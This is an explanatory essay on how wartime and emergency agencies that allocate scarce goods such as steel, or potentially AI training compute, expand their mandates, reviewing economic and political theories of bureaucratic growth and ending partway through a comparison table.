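# Scope creep in emergency agencies that allocate scarce production or computing power

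## Emergency allocation agencies and what counts as scope creep

An emergency allocation agency is a body that a government sets up in a war or other emergency to decide who receives a scarce good. Governments have done this for steel, shipping, fuel and food, usually because supply could not grow fast enough to meet a shortage and they did not want everything to go to the highest bidder. The law or order that founds the agency sets its mandate, which covers the goods it controls, its powers over them, the purposes it serves and how long it may operate. Scope creep is growth in any of these beyond the original mandate.

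Many emergency allocation agencies came to control more than they were set up to control. Others stayed narrow or closed when the emergency ended, and it is hard to tell how common each outcome is. The question is now relevant to AI policy because some writers want governments to control access to the computing power used for advanced AI.

### What an allocator does

Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons of steel this month and three users want 150 between them: a shipyard wants 70, a railway 50 and a maker of farm tools 30. In a market, the price rises until demand falls by 50 tons, and whoever is least able or willing to pay goes short. A government at war may not like the result, since the railway might go short and troops travel by rail. But if the government only holds the price down, demand stays at 150 tons and the mill must find another way to decide who gets the steel, perhaps by favouring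 old customers. An allocator makes that decision by a public rule instead of leaving it to the mill.

One such rule is the priority rating, a rank attached to an order. Suppliers must fill higher-ranked orders first. If the shipyard has the top rating, the railway has the next one and the toolmaker has none, the shipyard gets its 70 tons, the railway gets the remaining 30, and the toolmaker gets nothing.

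The United States still runs a scheme of this kind, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, under which the Commerce Department steers industrial goods toward defense. Under the federal purchasing rules on *Priorities and Allocations*, DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated ones. The scheme's own regulation, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, requires a firm that receives a rated order to place rated orders with its suppliers, so a rating on a ship also covers the plate and bolts used to build it. Suppliers may not charge extra for rated work.

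If the shipyard and the railway instead have the same rank, and together want 120 tons when only 100 are available, the ranking no longer settles who gets them. Under the American regulation, a supplier keeps to the equal-ranked orders it has already accepted, and among those that arrive on the same day it takes the ones with the earliest delivery dates. It must offer everyone else the earliest date it can manage. This is orderly, but an early order is not necessarily an important one, and these conflicts become more frequent as more orders carry a rating.

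Allocation avoids the clash by dividing a fixed supply into set quantities for named users, such as 55 tons for the shipyard, 30 for the railway and 15 for the toolmaker. Each user gets less than it wanted, but the mill can deliver everything that was promised.

A claimant is a department or user group that applies to the allocator for a share of the supply. The three steel users could each claim for themselves, but a war economy has too many users for that, so departments claim on their behalf. Under the American *Controlled Materials Plan* of the Second World War, the War Production Board divided the supply among claimant agencies and used central accounts to prevent them from overdrawing. Each agency then divided its share among its contractors. The U.S. Naval Institute (1943) counted fourteen claimants, among them the War and Navy Departments and the Office of Civilian Supply, all drawing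 quarterly allotments of steel, copper and aluminum.

American regulations use the word "allocation" more loosely. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 217.20 Definitions* defines an allocation order as any official action "to control the distribution of materials, services, or facilities" for an approved purpose. The Code's *Allocation Actions* lists three forms. A set-aside reserves capacity for future rated orders, a directive tells a firm to do something or to stop, and an allotment caps the quantity for a particular use. Only the allotment is allocation in the narrow sense. The Commerce Department may use these orders only where ratings cannot meet defense needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. It may not ration at the retail level, and every order must have start and end dates.

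When an order reaches its end date, the agency can still issue another one. A sunset clause ends the power itself on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The steel law, for example, might let the allocator work until 31 December and then lapse, even if steel is still short. The Defense Production Act of 1950, the Korean War statute that underlies the present American system, has a sunset clause covering most of its provisions. Levin (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, counted at least 53 renewals.

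Lawmakers could instead write in an end condition, an event specified in advance that ends the agency's task. The steel allocator might close once the mill has rolled 150 tons a month for three months running. When the agency closes would then depend on the shortage rather than a fixed date, though someone would still have to certify that the condition had been met.

### Training compute as a good to allocate

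Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying decimal numbers). It is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the training time in seconds, and the fraction of that capacity actually used. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of capacity for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2.

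A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a duty to notify the government. Belfield described 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard in 2024. Regulators would prefer to base their rules on what a system can do, but they often learn that only after training, so they use the amount of computation as a proxy for risk.

A threshold alone doesn't allocate anything, since every developer in the country could cross it if each complied with the rule. Allocation begins when somebody fixes a total and divides it, and there are two reasons to do so. One is scarcity, since Belfield wrote in 2024 that state-of-the-art AI chips were in short supply, and an agency could divide them among laboratories and ministries much as it would divide steel. The other is to limit dangerous training, which could be a reason even if chips were plentiful. Belfield suggests that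 governments let only developers who accept oversight accumulate the chips for the largest training runs. This would set no quotas, but a public body would decide who may have the chips.

When the controls can end depends on which of the two reasons justifies them. A chip shortage can end because factories catch up, but a limit on dangerous training lasts until someone judges that the danger is over, a judgment that cannot be made from production figures.

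### Four ways a mandate can grow

An allocator can take on more goods, starting with steel plate and later dividing scrap and coal as well. American rationing widened this way during the Second World War. According to the history that includes the chapter *Regulating the Flow of Materials*, the decision to ration gasoline nationwide came in September 1942, and shoes, meats and processed foods followed in the spring of 1943.

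An agency can also gain more powers over the goods it already controls, moving from ranking orders to fixing prices or seizing stocks. This growth is easy to overlook if one only lists commodities. An agency that allocates steel and one that also sets wages in the steel mills would both be listed as controlling steel, though the second has broader powers.

An agency's scope can grow when it applies the same ratings to the same materials, such as steel, for new purposes. The Defense Production Act lets the President use its powers to promote "national defense". Levin describes how Congress has broadened that term over the years, and it now covers energy production, homeland security and critical infrastructure. A supplier might not notice the change, because a rated order for a power station looks much like one for a warship.

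Finally, an agency can last longer than its founders provided for. If the founding order set an end date, the test is whether the agency continued past it; otherwise, the fair test is whether the agency outlasted the emergency that the order named. Either test must also account for exemptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that four provisions of the Act are exempt from its sunset clause.

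These dimensions can move in opposite directions. The 1950 Act originally let the President requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control credit. Congress let the four titles granting these powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The rest of the statute is still in force 73 years later, and it now serves wider purposes with fewer powers. Asking whether an authority has grown is therefore useful only if one specifies in which respect.

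A rule's scope can widen even if its wording doesn't change. Belfield notes that the 10²⁶ threshold is meant to rise over time so that it covers only a small number of systems. If lawmakers don't raise it as training runs get bigger, it will cover more developers each year without anyone deciding to expand it.

Growth in staff or budget is different from scope creep. An allocator that receives ten thousand applications instead of a hundred will hire clerks, but its mandate may not have changed. By Levin's figures, Congress put about $952 million into the Defense Production Act Fund, which pays for subsidies and purchases under the Act, over fiscal years 2010 to 2019, and at least $4.4 billion over 2020 to 2025. The power to subsidise producers already existed throughout. Conversely, one phrase added to a definition can create a new purpose without any extra spending. Budgets are easy to count,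 but a change in budget is at best a reason to check the mandate.

### Growth that a legislature votes for

Suppose the legislature debates the steel law and votes on the record to add copper. The agency then controls more than it did at its founding, but people disagree about whether this counts as scope creep.

Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the statute's whole history as a drift from limited wartime tool to general-purpose presidential power, under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". On this view, the expansion counts as scope creep even though Congress wrote the definition, because the test is how far the statute has moved from its original scope. Many small votes can add up to a change that no legislature would have approved all at once.

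The other view is that legislatures exist to change the law, and that it would be strange to want a mandate nobody could amend in an emergency. Farber (2026) points out in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the statute itself makes renewable energy a national defense priority. If so, a president who uses it for solar panels is applying the text, even if the result looks odd.

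Some proposals for expansion have been made publicly. The congressional auditor GAO found that defense contractors suffered less than others in the shortages of 1973 and early 1974 because they had priority ratings. It therefore recommended that Congress consider opening the priority system to nondefense programs of vital national interest, such as energy development.

Legislators can also vote to narrow a mandate. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would widen the definition of national defense to include public health events while limiting priority powers to declared emergencies and disasters. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026.

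In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) studied a term related to scope creep, used for data systems that outgrow their original uses. He defined function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change. He argues that the term is pejorative, and that people use it to demand a debate about a change that had passed for more of the same. By that standard, a single well-publicised vote to add copper to an agency's remit is not creep, though fifty unnoticed additions might be.

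And many votes are barely noticed. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the clause that extends the Defense Production Act to 11 December 2026 comes between provisions on a food aid program and on fees for regulating toxic substances. The President signed the stopgap law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities the law extended. Congress did vote for the extension, but it is less clear that many members were thinking about priority ratings when they did.

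Broad wording is also a problem because officials can later apply it to things legislators never discussed. In October 2026 the administration announced that it would use the Act to put $150 million into gasoline and diesel production to try to lower fuel prices, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported. Congress had voted for "energy production", but whether that covers lowering the price of diesel is open to argument.

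The practical answer is to count expansions approved by vote as growth, but label them as voted. Readers who consider them democratic adjustment can then exclude them and see how much growth remains.

### A common record for each case

Comparing agencies requires the same five facts about each. The table lists these facts for the Anglo-American Combined Production and Resources Board, a small and obscure body, with details from the National Archives' *Records of the War Production Board*.

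| Entry | What it covers | Combined Production and Resources Board |
|---|---|---|
| Original mandate | Goods, powers, purposes and duration at the founding | Integrate war production programs, coordinate military requirements, limit demands on shipping, meet essential civilian needs (June 1942) |
| Later reach | The same four things at their widest | A Canadian representative joined in November 1942; no wider mandate on record |
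| Authority for each step | Legislature, executive, court, or the agency acting alone | Presidential memorandum for the founding |
| Mechanism | What drove any growth | No growth to explain |
| Ending | Date of closure, and who took over the work | Closed 31 December 1945; five commodity committees took over allocation the next day |

This board closed within months of the war's end, but new committees continued its work of allocating rubber, coal, textiles, tin and hides. Someone counting agencies would record a closure, although a tin importer in January 1946 might not have noticed it.

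A larger problem with the choice of cases is that agencies that did a narrow job and closed left much less behind than agencies that grew, which made enemies, were involved in court cases and became the subjects of history books. For example, the Combined Raw Materials Board was founded in January 1942 and abolished on the last day of 1945, and its history in the National Archives' guide is two sentences long.

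The distortion can be large. Suppose that five of twenty agencies expanded, and that historians have written about all five but only three of the other fifteen. A reader of the literature would find that five of the eight agencies covered, or about 63%, expanded, when the true rate is 25%. Reading more of the same books will not correct this. A better sample starts from a list compiled for another reason, such as an archive's inventory of wartime agencies, although that too leaves out agencies that kept no papers.

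## Theories of why an agency's mandate expands

Economists, political scientists and lawyers have variously attributed the growth of emergency allocation agencies to the goods they allocate, their officials, the firms and departments that benefit, the emergency, or the wording of old laws. Which explanation is right matters to anyone designing an agency. If ambitious officials drive the growth, a legislature can change their incentives. But if shortages spread from one good to the next, even an unambitious official will end up controlling copper as well as steel.

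### Shortages that spread to other goods

The economist Ludwig von Mises, in *Middle-of-the-Road Policy Leads to Socialism* (1950), gave the classic account of spillover, in which controlling one good creates a shortage, evasion or distortion that leads to control of another. His example was a government that caps the price of milk because it thinks milk is too expensive for poor families.

Suppose three farms supply a town with equal amounts of milk, at costs of 40, 50 and 60 cents a litre, and the price is 60 cents. The government then caps the price at 52. The third farm now loses 8 cents on every litre, so it switches to butter or cheese, and the town's milk supply falls by a third. In the lecture version reprinted in Capitalism Magazine's *Interventionism vs Capitalism* (2022), the government asks the farmers why they produce less, finds that fodder is one of their costs, and caps the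 price of fodder too. If the third farm spends 30 cents a litre on fodder, a cap that lowers this to 22 lets it break even again. But the least efficient fodder growers now lose money and plant something else, so the government also caps the prices of the things they buy.

Mises thought this chain of controls would eventually extend to wages and even luxuries, because capital and labor would otherwise move to whatever the government had left free. "Control is indivisible", he wrote. He also rejected the argument that officials only need to be stricter. In a lecture on Mises Wire, he said that the Roman emperor Diocletian and the French revolutionaries had enforced maximum prices brutally and still failed.

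In the text published by the Mises Institute, expansion follows only if the government insists on both the low price and the full supply, because it can repeal its first decree at any step. It could also pay the third farm 8 cents a litre and leave fodder unregulated, which would cost the treasury money but require no new controls.

An agency that allocates goods without controlling prices can run into the same problem. A toolmaker who can't get steel buys aluminum, and aircraft factories then run short of it. Mills with orders for more plate need more coal, and more railway wagons to bring it. If this is why mandates grow, the added goods should be inputs to the original good or substitutes for it, and a shortage should appear in the records before each addition. Evidence against the theory would be an agency that controlled one good for years but not its substitutes, or that added unrelated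 goods. American oil price controls in the 1970s are a good place to look for such a chain.

Spillover should also reverse. Once steel is plentiful, toolmakers stop buying up aluminum, and the agency no longer has a reason to control it. Mises's mechanism can therefore explain why an agency takes on more goods during a shortage, but not why the agency continues afterward.

### Evasion and the edge of the rule

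Firms can also cause a spillover by evading a rule. Suppose a regulator limits an electricity company's profit. The company buys its coal from an unregulated firm with the same owners and pays double the going rate, so the owners collect the profit through the coal firm instead. The regulator can accept this or start examining coal contracts.

In *Regulation and the Free Market*, McKie (1970) argued that public utility regulators have to limit their reach because they cannot control everything a utility does. They find this hard because the decisions they regulate affect the ones they don't, and the final reactions may escape their control. Economists call this the tar-baby effect, after the folk tale in which a rabbit hits a figure made of tar and gets more stuck with every blow. Unlike in most theories of bureaucratic growth, the regulator may sincerely want to stay small.

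The boundary problem is the same difficulty at the edge of a rule, where activity keeps moving just outside the rule and the allocator keeps extending the rule to cover it. If an allocator controls steel plate more than 10 millimeters thick, mills will start selling plate of 9.5 millimeters. If the allocator then lowers the limit to 9, mills will start rolling 8.5.

How far an agency extends its rules to stop evasion depends on how much evasion there is. An allocator can tolerate 3 tons in 100 escaping its control, but if 40 escape, its allotments mean very little. Complaints about evasion should therefore accumulate in the agency's files before each extension, and the extension should cover the areas to which the activity moved. An agency that tolerated large-scale evasion for years, or extended its rules to areas where no activity had moved, would fit this theory poorly.

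### Officials who gain from a bigger budget

William Niskanen, an economist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, assumed in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) that officials try to maximise their bureau's total budget, since salary, reputation, power and patronage all tend to rise with it. He also assumed that a bureau sells its whole output to the legislature for a lump sum instead of charging by the unit, which lets it make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

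If the bureau produces Q units, the legislature values them at 100Q − Q², and they cost at least 60Q to produce. One more unit is worth about 100 − 2Q, so it makes sense to expand until 100 − 2Q = 60, at 20 units. Those units are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, for a gain of 400.

The bureau would rather offer 40 units for 2,400. They are worth exactly 2,400 to the legislature, which has no reason to refuse if the only alternative is nothing. They also cost 2,400 to produce, and the bureau can't offer more because 41 units would cost 2,460 and be worth only 2,419. Every unit after the twentieth costs more than it is worth, and these losses cancel the 400 gained on the first 20. An auditor looking for waste won't find any, because the bureau produces its 40 units as cheaply as possible, even though 40 is twice as many as it should produce.

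If the cost falls to 40 a unit, the efficient output becomes 30. The bureau now stops at 50, because an extra unit would be worth nothing to the legislature and the budget can't rise above 2,500. The work costs only 2,000, so the bureau has 500 to waste.

An emergency makes the output more valuable. If the unit cost is again 60 and the legislature's valuation rises to 110Q − Q², the efficient output rises from 20 to 25 and the bureau's from 40 to 50. The bureau's output is twice the efficient level in both cases, but this ratio depends on constant unit costs. In Niskanen's own example, where costs rise with output, a competitive industry produces 100 units and a bureau about 167.

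Niskanen expected bureaus to put a good deal of effort into promoting demand for their work. He also thought the main interest in continuing a bureau "(or a war)" would come from the bureau itself and its suppliers.

The model in which an agency's director seeks a bigger budget doesn't fully explain scope creep in an allocator, because the agency's budget is tiny compared with the value of the goods it directs. Two hundred clerks might decide where a whole country's steel goes. A director who only wants a bigger budget can hire another two hundred to check the same forms, without changing the mandate. The model explains scope creep only with the added assumption that taking on new goods or powers is the easiest way to win money.

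Political scientists have also criticised the assumption of a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, Miller and Moe examined possible bargains between a bureau and a legislature and concluded that budget-maximising officials do not necessarily cause overproduction. In the example, a legislature that knew the unit cost was 60 could order 20 units and pay 1,200.

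According to the study notes at adambrown.info, Niskanen later assumed that officials maximise the discretionary budget, which is the difference between what the legislature pays and what the output costs, rather than the total budget. In the example, this difference is 40Q − Q², which is largest at 20 units, the efficient output. The bureau now produces the efficient amount and keeps the 400, so the model no longer predicts excess output.

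It is hard to say which version is right. Niskanen proposed comparing bureaus with private firms that make similar products, but he admitted that this would be most difficult for a sole producer such as the Department of Defense. A wartime steel allocator has no private counterpart either. Researchers can at least check whether the agency asked for its new tasks and whether it received money for them. Neither version easily explains why an agency would turn down funded work.

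### Agencies that turn down work

Some agencies don't try to expand their mandates. The political scientist James Q. Wilson collected examples of them, and he thought the power-hungry bureau was mostly a stereotype. In *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, he describes the Registry of Motor Vehicles in Watertown, Massachusetts, which could have argued for handling taxes and parking fines along with drivers' licenses but never seems to have tried.

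A review of Wilson's book *Bureaucracy* by the policy consultant davekasten gives three cases that contradict the theory that agencies try to maximise their budgets. The FBI did not want money for narcotics investigations, because drug trafficking can't be solved the way a kidnapping can. The Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp program, which made up two-thirds of its budget. The armed services accepted lower budgets in return for less oversight from the Pentagon.

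Wilson argues that agencies value their autonomy, meaning a clear task that they know how to do and few outsiders telling them how to do it. New responsibilities bring critics and rivals, and sometimes an unfamiliar kind of work. A steel allocator might therefore welcome the job of allocating copper, since the same staff could use the same forms. It would be much less keen to set wages in the steel mills and face pressure from the unions. If Wilson is right, mandates should expand more easily to similar goods than to unfamiliar powers, and an agency that campaigned for a job unlike its own would be evidence against his theory.

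But an unwilling agency can still grow. The Social Security Administration was good at sending pensions to old people and hated having to decide who was disabled enough for benefits. Morale collapsed and deadlines slipped, but Congress had given it the job, so it had to continue. Wilson's cases are therefore better evidence about who causes growth than about how much occurs. They are also hand-picked, so they don't show how often agencies refuse. Wilson didn't claim to have a general theory. In The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012), his former student John DiIulio recalls that Wilson directly criticised theorists who explained regulators as rational budget maximisers.

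In the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy's bureau-shaping model, officials are still self-interested, but senior officials want interesting, high-status work close to ministers more than a bigger budget. Running a large routine operation gets in the way of that work, so they will happily hand the operation to somebody else, even if their department's budget shrinks.

Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, tested Dunleavy's model on the Next Steps agencies, which British governments set up from 1988 to take routine work out of departments. The model predicts that senior officials would have encouraged the change and ended up with less management to do. The researchers interviewed 77 serving and retired senior officials from four departments and found that politicians had played the major role and that senior officials did more managing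 afterwards, which some said they enjoyed. The sample was not representative, and officials may describe their motives more favourably in hindsight, but the interviewees were the kind of officials whose preferences the model is meant to describe.

Under the bureau-shaping model, an agency that allocates scarce resources would keep the decisions about priorities and leave the paperwork to others. The Controlled Materials Plan partly fits this pattern, since it left dealings with individual contractors to the claimant agencies, but workload could explain that equally well. If the model is right, an allocator's mandate might widen while its staff shrinks.

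Self-interest could even lead officials to supply too little. *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, a handbook chapter on these theories, describes early models in which officials create artificial scarcity and profit from it. Allocators have a motive to do this, because they matter only while the good is short, and an opportunity, because they often compile the figures on the shortage. One could test this by comparing an agency's late forecasts of shortage with the stocks that turned up afterwards.

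### Beneficiaries who ask for more

Sometimes the pressure to keep controls comes from outside the agency. Suppose controls let each of ten firms buy metal for $100,000 a year less than it is worth, and cost a million consumers $2 a year each. The consumers lose $2 million and the firms gain only $1 million. But each firm would spend up to $100,000 a year to keep the controls, while a consumer has little reason to write even a letter over $2.

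The economist Mancur Olson explained the imbalance in his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. Every consumer would benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they had helped, so most leave it to others. Ten firms, by contrast, can meet in one room and notice which of them hasn't contributed. George Stigler concluded in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own advantage. Kahn's *The Politics of Unregulation* summarizes the public-choice view that grew out of such work, which holds that representative government gives unwarranted weight to small groups whose interests may be directly opposed to the public's.

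Allocation can also protect established firms from new competitors. Agencies often divide a scarce good in proportion to what each firm bought in some earlier year, so a firm founded after that year gets little or nothing. Older firms therefore have a reason to defend the controls even when the good is no longer very scarce. Government claimants can behave the same way, since a navy department that gets steel plate ahead of everyone else has little reason to want a return to the market.

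Wilson gave some support to this idea in a 1975 essay, written before the book discussed above. University of Vermont's *James Q. Wilson's "The Rise of the Bureaucratic State" (1975)* quotes him: "A benefit once bestowed cannot easily be withdrawn." He also thought legislators were pleased to grant whatever an administrator might refuse. But he did not think that special interests inevitably capture an agency. According to The Regulatory Review, by the last edition of his textbook he thought agencies faced many competing critics, partly because the courts had made it easier for outsiders to intervene.

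That objection is serious for a steel allocator. Shipyards may be few and well organised, but so are steel mills, and mill owners who could sell at a higher price want the controls removed. When both sides can lobby, the theory predicts a conflict but no clear winner. Its predictions are better where the losers are scattered, as consumers usually are.

If the theory is right, firms with allotments should ask for an extension just before controls lapse, and controls with few, organised beneficiaries should last longer than the rest. The clearest evidence against it would be a legislature ending controls despite protests from those who gained from them. Congress did this in peacetime when it deregulated American airlines in 1978, despite opposition from most of the large carriers. It later abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled their fares and routes.

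### Growth that outlasts the emergency

Mises and Niskanen would expect much the same in an emergency as at any other time. Other writers focus on the emergency itself. In a 1961 book, the British economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman found that their country's public spending had risen in steps around the world wars. They argued that in normal times, spending is held down by the level of tax voters will tolerate. A war makes much higher taxes acceptable, and once people are used to paying them, the government can keep part of the money for other things. They called this the displacement effect.

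The displacement effect is a theory about government spending, so it has little direct bearing on an allocator, which may cost almost nothing to run. It could help explain why a postwar government can afford to keep one running. If spending fell back to its old path soon after a war, that would count against the theory, but it would not show whether the allocator still had its powers.

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economic historian Robert Higgs argued that government grows in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back, a pattern known as the ratchet effect. Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, point out that his framework covers both the size of government and its scope, meaning the range of things it does.

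After a crisis, government control may stay above its pre-crisis level partly because it was already growing. For example, an index of government control might stand at 100 and normally rise by 2 a year. A crisis pushes it up to 150, and after five years it has come down to 120. Without the crisis it would have reached 110, so the ratchet accounts for 10 points of the increase and the old trend for the other 10. Comparing only before and after would attribute all 20 points to the crisis.

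Higgs divides the process into five phases. The first is normal times, when government grows slowly and most people would object to an official allocating steel. The second is expansion, when the public demands action and the government finds commands cheaper than taxes, at least on paper. If steel costs $50 a ton under controls and would cost $80 on an open market, a government that needs 70 tons saves $2,100 by giving its orders a priority rating. The toolmaker who goes without steel bears part of the cost, which never appears in a budget.

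In the mature phase the controls are at their widest, firms have adapted to them, and courts have usually upheld them. Retrenchment follows when the emergency ends and people want their freedom back. It is incomplete, so the new normal period begins with a higher level of control than the old trend would have reached. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, Higgs (2009) says that opportunists inside and outside government are active in every phase, and that some emergency agencies, laws and court decisions outlast all the phases.

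The economist Christopher Coyne explains in the Mercatus Center's *The Research Program of Robert Higgs* that a crisis is not enough by itself to produce permanent growth in government, because the public's ideology may hold the government back. But if people accept emergency controls, the experience can change their ideology, and measures that once seemed shocking start to look normal. *Delineating the Dead Hand of the Past*, a review of Higgs's book, gives the example of price and wage controls, which are a little easier to accept the second time.

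An allocator could therefore close on schedule and still have a ratchet effect. The evidence would appear in the next crisis, when the government set up a similar agency faster and with less opposition. Higgs has complained that statistical tests, which mostly track spending, miss this sort of legacy. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he gives the example of a well-connected generation of officials who shaped American foreign and defense policy for decades after the Second World War. His point about spending data is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If neither a closed agency nor a smaller budget counts as evidence against the theory, anyone testing it has to specify what would.

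Some of the legacies Higgs describes are easier to check, such as New York City's rent controls, which he traces to the Second World War in Econlib's *Government Growth*. He also separates the size, scope and power of government there, and claims that growth in one eventually tends to bring growth in the others. The Social Security Act increased scope and power in 1935 but had little effect on federal spending for two decades. The Defense Production Act fits this claim less well, because its powers shrank while its purposes widened.

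### What stops the ratchet from turning back

Warren Samuels, an economist who studied how law shapes markets, objected that Higgs writes as though government enters the economy during a crisis. Samuels thought government was always there, because law decides who owns what and which promises a court will enforce. When an emergency begins, the law gives a shipyard the right to be served first by a steel mill that could previously sell to whoever paid most. One could describe this as more government or as government backing a different party. Samuels also complained that Higgs had neglected other explanations of the same history.

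This is a good objection to sweeping claims about the growth of the state as a whole, for which there is no neutral baseline. It is weaker against claims about a single agency, because the agency's founding law provides one. If the law authorized control only of steel and the agency now controls copper, its mandate has grown, whatever one thinks about property rights.

In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), written after the attacks of September 2001, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued against those who insist on enforcing the Constitution just as strictly in an emergency as at other times. One argument for strict enforcement is that emergencies work like a ratchet, each leaving the executive with more power than it had before. Posner and Vermeule could not find a political mechanism that would keep this power from shrinking again, as the catch in a mechanical ratchet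 keeps the wheel from turning back.

If a legislative majority could create the steel allocator in March, a majority could abolish it in December. People may be used to the controls by then, but they accepted those controls despite being used to free markets. A ratchet could also expand liberty, if peacetime rights were easier to extend than to withdraw. Posner and Vermeule also doubt that permanent growth would always be bad. In *Emergencies and political change*, a reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, they stress that upheaval can free a country from a paralysed status quo.

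Several mechanisms could plausibly keep an emergency economic agency in place after the emergency ends. The most obvious is legislative procedure. Creating an agency and abolishing it both take a law, which in the United States has to get through two chambers and past the President. During the emergency, legislators pass the law quickly. Afterwards, a committee chairman with a shipyard in his district can hold up the repeal, and the agency continues unless a repeal passes.

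A sunset clause reverses the effect of inertia, because an agency's powers expire unless the legislature renews them. Sunset clauses therefore help test whether procedure is what keeps mandates from shrinking. If it is, powers with a sunset should usually lapse. If legislatures keep renewing them, as Congress has with the Defense Production Act, something stronger than inertia must be sustaining them, such as organised beneficiaries or a real continuing need.

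In 2025 the *Independent Review*, a journal of the libertarian Independent Institute, published a symposium on Higgs that suggests further explanations. Novak argues that people who gained privileges in a crisis defend them by mixing self-interest with moral argument. A firm with a steel allotment, for example, will defend it on national security grounds and may believe the argument. This explanation combines Higgs's emphasis on ideology with Olson's on lobbies, and it is the closest in the symposium to the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule wanted.

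Another of the papers, as Hall and Yonk summarise it, looks at relations between the United States and China since the 1970s. Each country's intervention counts as a crisis for the other, which then intervenes more, so neither gets a quiet period in which to retrench. A paper on nuclear weapons describes something similar within one country, where the Soviet threat followed so soon after Nazi Germany that the crises compounded each other. If this is right, an allocator should be hardest to close when a second emergency begins before the first is over, or when the emergency is a rivalry with no natural end.

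The remaining paper concerns Operation Warp Speed, the American program to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. It treats continued federal funding after the emergency as a possible ratchet. But the virus was still circulating, which could also explain the funding, so testing this idea would first require an estimate of how much the government would have spent without the earlier program.

All four papers start from Higgs's framework, and the symposium's two editors each co-wrote one of them, so the collection extends the theory more than it tests it. The nuclear paper also shows a problem with treating ideology as a cause. Ideology is part of the explanation for the growth of American arsenals, but also for their shrinkage, which began in the mid-1960s. If it can explain both, researchers have to measure it beforehand.

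The word "crisis" can be defined just as loosely. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed to Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and still acquired a large government. A commenter on Econlib (2014) replied that Sweden had still experienced the wars as crises, and that its figures showed only partial retrenchment after 1945. That may be true, but if living near a war counts as a crisis, few European countries could serve as a counterexample.

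### Old laws with new uses

In work published in 2010, the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen described how institutions can slowly become quite different without anyone abolishing them. In layering, lawmakers add new rules to old ones, as when Congress amends a steel law to add copper. In conversion, the rules stay the same and people put them to new purposes. Officials might decide, for example, that the phrase "essential metals" in the old steel law includes copper.

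Which kind of change occurs depends on whether opponents can block a change in the law and how much room the text leaves for interpretation. When opponents are strong and the wording is tight, reformers who can't replace a law add to it. Loose wording makes conversion more likely, particularly where nobody can stop the officials who reinterpret it. Mahoney and Thelen also describe drift, in which a rule stays the same while conditions change. A compute threshold that lawmakers never raise would be an example.

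The Institute of Economic Affairs (2016), a free-market think tank in London, gives a more hostile account of layering. It argues that when one regulation fails, governments add another in the hope that it will work, and that the layers make government less accountable. This is close to Mises's argument, but it covers failures from any cause, not only shortages.

Under this theory, how an allocator's mandate grows depends on the wording of its statute. If the statute lists specific goods, the mandate should grow through amendments, which can be dated and counted. Officials can expand a mandate based on a broad phrase like "national defense" by memo, so the record of votes will understate how far it has spread. The Defense Production Act has probably changed in both ways. Evidence against the theory would be a mandate that grew mainly through new, separate laws and agencies, or broad wording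 that officials left unused for decades despite good reason to use it.

Layering and conversion describe how a mandate grows but not who wants it to grow, so they are compatible with any of the other theories.

### Telling the theories apart

If an agency that allocates steel starts allocating copper too, nearly every theory here could explain the change, so the change alone is weak evidence for any of them. The events just before it help distinguish between the theories. Copper may have run short because steel users switched to it, or the agency may have asked for authority over copper in its budget request. Copper users may have lobbied for a guaranteed share. Or the legislature may have assigned copper to an agency that didn't want it, which would be evidence against Niskanen's theory and for Wilson's.

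Timing also helps distinguish these theories. Spillover should be strongest while the shortage lasts. Lobbying by beneficiaries and the ratchet effect matter most after it ends, when an agency's closure or survival also becomes informative. More than one cause can operate in the same agency. For example, its expansion might begin with a real copper shortage and end with copper users defending their quotas.

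| Theory | What drives growth | What to expect of an allocator | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading shortages | Control of one good makes another scarce | Adds inputs and substitutes, after a recorded shortage; sheds them when supply recovers | Substitutes stay free for years, or the new goods are unrelated |
| Evasion and boundaries | Activity moves just outside the rule | Extends rules to where the activity went, perhaps reluctantly | Large evasion brings no new rules |
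| Budget maximising | Officials gain from a larger budget | Asks for new tasks that bring money | Refuses or gives away funded work |
| Autonomy | Officials protect a familiar task; outsiders impose others | Accepts similar goods, resists unfamiliar powers | Campaigns for work unlike its own |
| Bureau-shaping | Senior officials want high-status policy work | Keeps decisions on priorities, hands off routine work | Senior officials seek out routine operations |
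| Organised beneficiaries | A few large gainers outlobby many small losers | Holders of allotments ask for extensions as the end approaches | Controls end over their protests |
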